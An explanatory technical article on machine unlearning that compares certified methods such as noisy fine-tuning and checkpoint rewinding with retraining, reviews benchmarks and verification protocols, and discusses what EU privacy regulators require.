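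A method that sees only the original model and the forget set has a more basic problem because it may lack the information needed to match retraining. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) studies datasets that produce nearly the same original model but clearly different retrained ones after the same deletion. In the median example, if the five people had been aged 20, 35, 40, 50 and 60, the website would still have published 40, but after the 60-year-old left, the correct median would have been 35 instead of 30. Someone who knows only the old median and the deleted age can't tell which is correct. Matching retraining here requires information about the remaining people, and publishing the correct median reveals some of it.

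### What the comparison can settle

Retraining is a sound standard for unlearning when the aim is to remove the influence of particular examples. Evaluators have to state how they trained the reference models, including how they handled near-copies of those examples, and check whether the unlearned models differ from the reference models by more than the reference models differ from one another. A developer who wants to remove a concept, or a fault whose causes are only partly known, needs a different standard.

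Passing this test does not prove to an outsider that the developer applied the method to a particular request. A close match to retraining also does not protect the people whose data remain, so a developer who publishes an updated model after every deletion has to assess the risk to them separately.

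## Should these methods be judged by practical tests or by certification?

A test only shows how much of the deleted data's influence one attack can detect, and stronger attacks such as U-LiRA have repeatedly detected more. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε = 1 and a tiny δ, an attacker who is given either an unlearned model or a reference model, with equal probability, can guess which it is correctly at most about 73% of the time. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, so a certificate is of little use unless its ε is small.

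### Noisy fine-tuning

The survey *SoK* lists noisy fine-tuning, approximate Newton steps and noisy gradient descent among the certified methods for deep networks. Noisy fine-tuning makes the fewest assumptions. Koloskova and colleagues first shrink the original weights, treated as one long vector, to a length of at most C₀. They then repeat the step

θ ← θ − η(clip(g) + λθ) + ξ

where g is the gradient on the retain set, "clip" shortens it to a length of at most C₁, λ sets a steady pull of all weights towards zero, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The reference is a retrained model that goes through the same steps.

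The proof tracks the distance between the two models. After the initial shrinking, they are at most 2C₀ apart, whatever the data were. Each clipped gradient can add at most 2ηC₁ to the gap, the pull towards zero reduces it, and the noise hides part of what remains. The argument holds for any shape of loss. After the noisy steps, the developer repairs the network with ordinary training on the retain set, which cannot weaken the guarantee because it never uses the forgotten data.

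Koloskova and colleagues reached ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with a random 10% of the data as the forget set, but on very small networks. Their CIFAR-10 network had about 20,000 weights, compared with 11 million in a ResNet-18. Unlearning took 23 epochs to get back to 50% accuracy, while retraining took 30. The saving was larger at lower accuracy targets and shrank as the compute budget grew.

Network size matters because, when noise of a given strength is added to every weight, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Noise of 0.01 per weight has a length of about 1.4 in the small network and about 33 in a ResNet-18, while the clipped gradient has length at most C₁ in both.

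To handle a larger network, Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and applied training and unlearning only to three new layers on top. The certificate covers the whole network because the frozen part was never trained on the private data. On CIFAR-100, their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, while retraining the same layers took 34. Training those layers with differential privacy from the start, which makes later unlearning unnecessary, did not exceed 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with a much weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 50).

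The method can fail badly on a full network. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

### A certificate that covers every starting point

Dolgova and Stich also give a reason to expect trouble. The proof holds for any two starting points of limited length, and random weights are such a starting point. Call a run a failure if the final accuracy is below some target. The certificate then implies

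Pr[failure from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[failure from trained weights] + 2δ

At ε = 1, if 5% of runs from the trained network fail to produce an accurate network, at most about 14% of runs from random weights can fail. A run from random weights on the retain set is retraining, so retraining would usually succeed in the same number of steps. The method therefore cannot reliably produce an accurate network in fewer steps than retraining needs.

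This casts some doubt on the seven-epoch saving. If the small CIFAR-10 network reliably reaches 50% accuracy in 23 epochs after unlearning, a randomly initialized network put through the same steps should do so almost as reliably. The saving would then come mainly from a better training recipe rather than from what the original network had learned.

Dolgova and Stich describe this as a tension rather than an impossibility. The argument assumes that a slightly less reliable result takes about as long to reach as the original one, which may not always be true. It also applies only when the number of steps is fixed in advance, and it is weak when ε is large.

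Their remedy divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so that each step disturbs less of the network. It also replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are when both use the same random seed and data order. In a test that removed one CIFAR-10 class, unlearning took 0.85 minutes and gave 83.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 46 minutes and 86.1% for retraining.

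The weak point is the distance estimate, which Dolgova and Stich take from ten pairs of training runs. They present the guarantee as conditional on the true distance being no larger than this estimate. If an eleventh pair behaves like the first ten, it has a 1-in-11 chance of being further apart than any of them, which is far higher than the certificate's δ of 1 in 100,000. The 0.85 minutes also exclude the 20 training runs needed for the estimate, and a different kind of deletion needs a new one.

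### Rewinding to a checkpoint

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) adds noise only after training. The developer trains for T steps, keeps a copy of the weights from K steps before the end, and adds noise to the final weights. To handle a deletion request, the developer goes back to the saved copy, trains for K steps on the retain set, and adds noise again. If K equals T, this is full retraining.

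The proof compares the rewound run with a run that used only the retain set from the start. Both begin from the same weights and drift apart slowly, because the forget set contributes only a small part of each gradient. For m forgotten examples out of n, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nLε)

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K

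where G is the greatest length of any example's gradient and L here limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. The powers are the problem, since they let the possible drift grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Mu and Klabjan's experiment on hospital records shows how strongly the required noise, σ, depends on the number of training steps. They estimated G at 0.59 and L at 0.21, and trained for 78 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01. Suppose the developer removes 1% of the data, repeats the last tenth of training and wants ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If training had taken 78 steps, each on the full dataset as the theorem assumes, σ would be about 0.045. But the experiment used batches of 2,048 records, which makes about 3,600 steps. For that many steps, the formula gives a σ of about 500, which would make any network useless.

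The constants are uncertain too. The proof requires bounds that hold everywhere, but Mu and Klabjan estimated L from 100 random points around the trained weights, and the largest value in a sample can be below the true maximum. They did replace the ReLU activations with smooth ones and leave out batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, to bring the networks closer to the theory.

Rewinding did fairly well as a practical method. On a ResNet-18 that classified the faces of 100 celebrities by gender, removing about 2% of the data took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 for the original training. The network then ranked a random pair of test faces from the two classes correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% after retraining. The main comparison set σ to 0.01 for every certified method, so it doesn't show how accurate the network would be with a small ε. A simple membership attack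 scored 57% after this rewinding and 50% after retraining. The difference is only about twice the variation between runs of the attack, but it shows why certified methods still need testing.

Other certificates have similar difficulties. Mu and Klabjan left out one noisy-gradient method because its developers said that the bound for non-convex losses was too loose to use in practice. A Newton-step method took 294 seconds to unlearn the hospital records, longer than the 266 seconds its training took. Another method deletes almost instantly but needed 4.2 days of training on the faces. It took that long even though it stored the necessary information only for the examples that would later be deleted, and a real developer could not know which those were. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) lists δ = 1 among its default experimental settings. Read literally,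 that setting guarantees nothing, because both inequalities in the definition hold for any two models when δ is 1.

Better proofs may reduce the noise, but they can't remove every limit. For strongly convex losses, where the theory is most complete, Regehr and colleagues proved that the part of the error due to deletion scales as

(m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

where d is the number of weights. Retraining gives (m/n)². With 20,000 weights and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.9999, so a certified method can't be noticeably more accurate than retraining until ε is roughly as large as the number of weights, and by then the guarantee means nothing. The result leaves open how much computation a certified method can save, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

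### What a practical standard would require

Certificates with an ε near 1 exist mainly for small networks and for small additions to public networks, so a developer with a larger network who won't rely on tests has to retrain.

For some purposes, a certificate would also guarantee the wrong thing. If a developer has found only some of an attacker's poisoned images, it would guarantee that the network is close to a retrained model that is itself poisoned. Testing the network on new images with the attacker's trigger gives better evidence, because it directly measures whether the trigger still works. A developer who removes outdated records to improve predictions may need to measure only the accuracy on recent data. Certification is most useful for privacy requests, since the person concerned cares about attacks that the developer didn't think of.

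Where a certificate isn't available, a developer can ask five things of a method:

- It withstands the strongest comparison with retrained models that the developer can afford, including on the examples the network had memorised most.
- It keeps accuracy on retained and new data, including data that resemble the forget set.
- It saves computation after counting the tuning and the tests.
- It gives similar results across random seeds, forget sets and datasets, with settings fixed beforehand.
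- It doesn't make the retained examples easier to identify.

Many papers give too little information for others to check these points. *MUBox*, a benchmark from 2025, reviewed 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers. About 57% had public code, and fewer than half of those gave full instructions for running it.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

*MUBox* tests 23 methods with the settings from their original papers. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for three kinds of deletion. The number in brackets is the difference between the method's accuracy on the forget set and a retrained model's, in percentage points, so it should be close to zero. MSG is the competition entry called Kookmin earlier. CT, another entry, swaps the rows and columns of the convolutional weights and then trains on the retain set.

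| Model | 1,000 images of one class | 1,000 images of all classes | One whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.0 | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| SCRUB | 92.9 (+6.6) | 93.3 (+9.9) | 83.6 (0.0) |
| SalUn | 93.1 (+6.6) | 92.6 (+8.5) | 84.3 (+3.5) |
| SSD | 82.4 (−93.4) | 50.1 (−38.1) | 83.8 (0.0) |
| MSG | 83.4 (−9.4) | 84.2 (−2.2) | 77.3 (+10.5) |
| CT | 65.6 (−30.6) | 65.6 (−21.9) | 60.9 (+3.4) |

SSD nearly matches retraining when the forget set is a whole class, but it ruins the network's accuracy when the forget set is 1,000 scattered images. SCRUB and SalUn keep the network accurate throughout, but on the two partial deletions they still classify all or nearly all of the forget set correctly. An evaluator who tested only whole classes, the most common choice in the literature, would rate all three methods highly.

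The choice of attack can also reverse a test's conclusion. After SalUn had removed 1,000 images of one class, an attack based on the network's confidence labelled 99.3% of them as unseen, compared with 13.7% after retraining. An attack based only on whether the network was right labelled none of them as unseen, compared with 6.6% after retraining. A paper that took high scores as success would report excellent forgetting with the first attack and none with the second. SalUn did not match the retrained model on either attack, scoring too high on the first and too low on the second.

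Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about MSG and CT. They tested 18 methods on five image datasets, with a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer and ten random seeds for each combination. MSG and CT were the most consistent methods in accuracy and speed, and both did well against U-LiRA. Fanchuan, which won the competition, was less reliable on other datasets and networks.

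Tuning probably explains most of the disagreement. *MUBox* ran the competition entries with the settings published for the face dataset. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method and kept the one that came closest to a retrained model's accuracy and made the forgotten examples hardest for a simple attack to detect. Their benchmark therefore shows how well a method can work when a developer can tune it against retrained models. *MUBox* shows how well it works when a developer takes the settings from the paper, which is closer to the situation that approximate unlearning is meant for. With CT, that developer would lose 27 points of test accuracy.

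The last of the five criteria, the exposure of retained examples, gets the least attention. Unlearning can increase this exposure, but neither benchmark uses it as a main measure.

### When testing takes more computation than retraining

In *MUBox*, SCRUB took 3% as long as retraining and SalUn 8%. These figures count a single run with settings already chosen.

Cadet and colleagues' U-LiRA test gives an idea of the full amount. For each method, it used 64 trained models, 640 unlearning runs, and 32 searches of 200 runs each to find good settings. Suppose that each training run takes as much computation as one retraining and each unlearning run takes 5% of that:

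| Work | Runs | Computation, in retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Training shadow models | 64 | 64 |
| Unlearning | 640 | 32 |
| Tuning | 6,400 | 320 |
| Total | | 416 |

A developer with one deletion request would need 416 times as much computation to tune and check the unlearning method as to do the retraining it was meant to replace. Cutting the tuning to 300 runs reduces the total to 111 times, but those runs alone take as much computation as 15 retrainings.

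A developer may need to run the test only once. Each later request saves 95% of the computation needed for a retraining, so the savings make up for the larger test after 438 requests and the smaller one after 117. A company that runs one network for years and receives similar requests every week could reach those totals.

This works only if the test results carry over to later requests. They may when the network, the kind of data and the size of the deletions stay the same, but SSD's results show how much can change with the forget set alone. Repeated deletion also changes the network, so after 400 rounds of unlearning it is no longer the one the developer tested. A test of one deletion doesn't show how well the four-hundredth will work. Certificates have an advantage here, because Mu and Klabjan's formula shows how the guarantee weakens as deletions accumulate.

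The developer can also collect requests and retrain once for all of them. For 117 requests, this takes one retraining, while approximate unlearning takes as much computation as 111 retrainings for the tests and about 6 for the unlearning runs. Approximate unlearning saves computation compared with collecting requests only when they can't wait for the next scheduled retraining. A developer who retrains on a schedule can also use each retrained model to check how well the unlearning since the previous retraining worked.

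### Proving a deletion to someone else

All of these tests rely on the developer wanting to know whether the data was removed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, distinguish such testing from verification, where the developer may be dishonest and the person who asked for deletion wants proof. An outsider can't compare the network with a retrained model, and a dishonest developer can report whatever test results are convenient.

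Zhang and colleagues studied two ways to check whether a developer has unlearned data. In the first, people plant trigger examples in their own data, ask the developer to delete it, and test whether the trigger still works. In the second, the developer provides a record of the retraining for someone else to repeat. A dishonest developer could pass both checks and still keep information from the deleted data, even when the second check allowed no numerical error.

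Cryptography can at least prove which computation took place. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol for this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model and its training data, a short code that fixes both without revealing them.
2. Whenever the developer adds data, a cryptographic proof shows that the agreed training procedure produced the new model.
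3. After a deletion request, a second proof shows that the agreed unlearning procedure ran correctly.
4. The person who made the request also receives a proof that their example is absent from the new training set.

Checking a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. Each update's proof is linked to the next, so the developer can't delete an example and quietly add it back later. The developer also commits to the data before anyone asks for a deletion, which deals with the forged training logs described earlier.

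The protocol doesn't show whether the procedure works, though. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented it for retraining, Amnesiac unlearning and a form of gradient ascent. With gradient ascent, the person would receive a valid proof that the developer had raised the loss on their example the agreed number of times and removed the example from the list of training data. The proof wouldn't show whether the example still influenced the network, and tests have found weaknesses in gradient ascent. Proof of execution is therefore useful only alongside a certificate or good test results for the procedure. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried the protocol on linear and logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than the networks people most want to avoid retraining.

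### What regulators ask for

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". It doesn't mention models, retraining or any measure like ε, though papers on unlearning often say that privacy law requires developers to remove a person's influence from trained models. Developers normally have one month to act on a request, which they can extend by two more for complex cases. If a network takes a few days to train, they have time to collect requests and retrain.

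Erasure extends to a model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain it through queries, given all the means "reasonably likely to be used". The evidence regulators may consider includes how the developer prepared the data and trained the model, and how well the model resists known attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

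A standard based on what a realistic attacker could learn is closer to a practical test than to certification. A developer might meet it with a model that U-LiRA can still distinguish from a retrained one, because few outsiders could run U-LiRA. But the test has to use strong attacks, and a logistic regression on the losses would provide only weak evidence. A certificate with a small ε would be relevant evidence about the deleted examples, but it would not be enough, because it doesn't protect the people whose data remain.

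National regulators have some discretion in applying this. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said in February 2025 that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model, and that where the right applies, it would take into account the reasonable solutions available to the developer. A developer who relies on approximate unlearning under such a rule would have to show that retraining was disproportionate and that the substitute worked. Disproportion is easiest to argue for the largest models, but nobody can afford to retrain those models to provide the comparison that would show the substitute worked.
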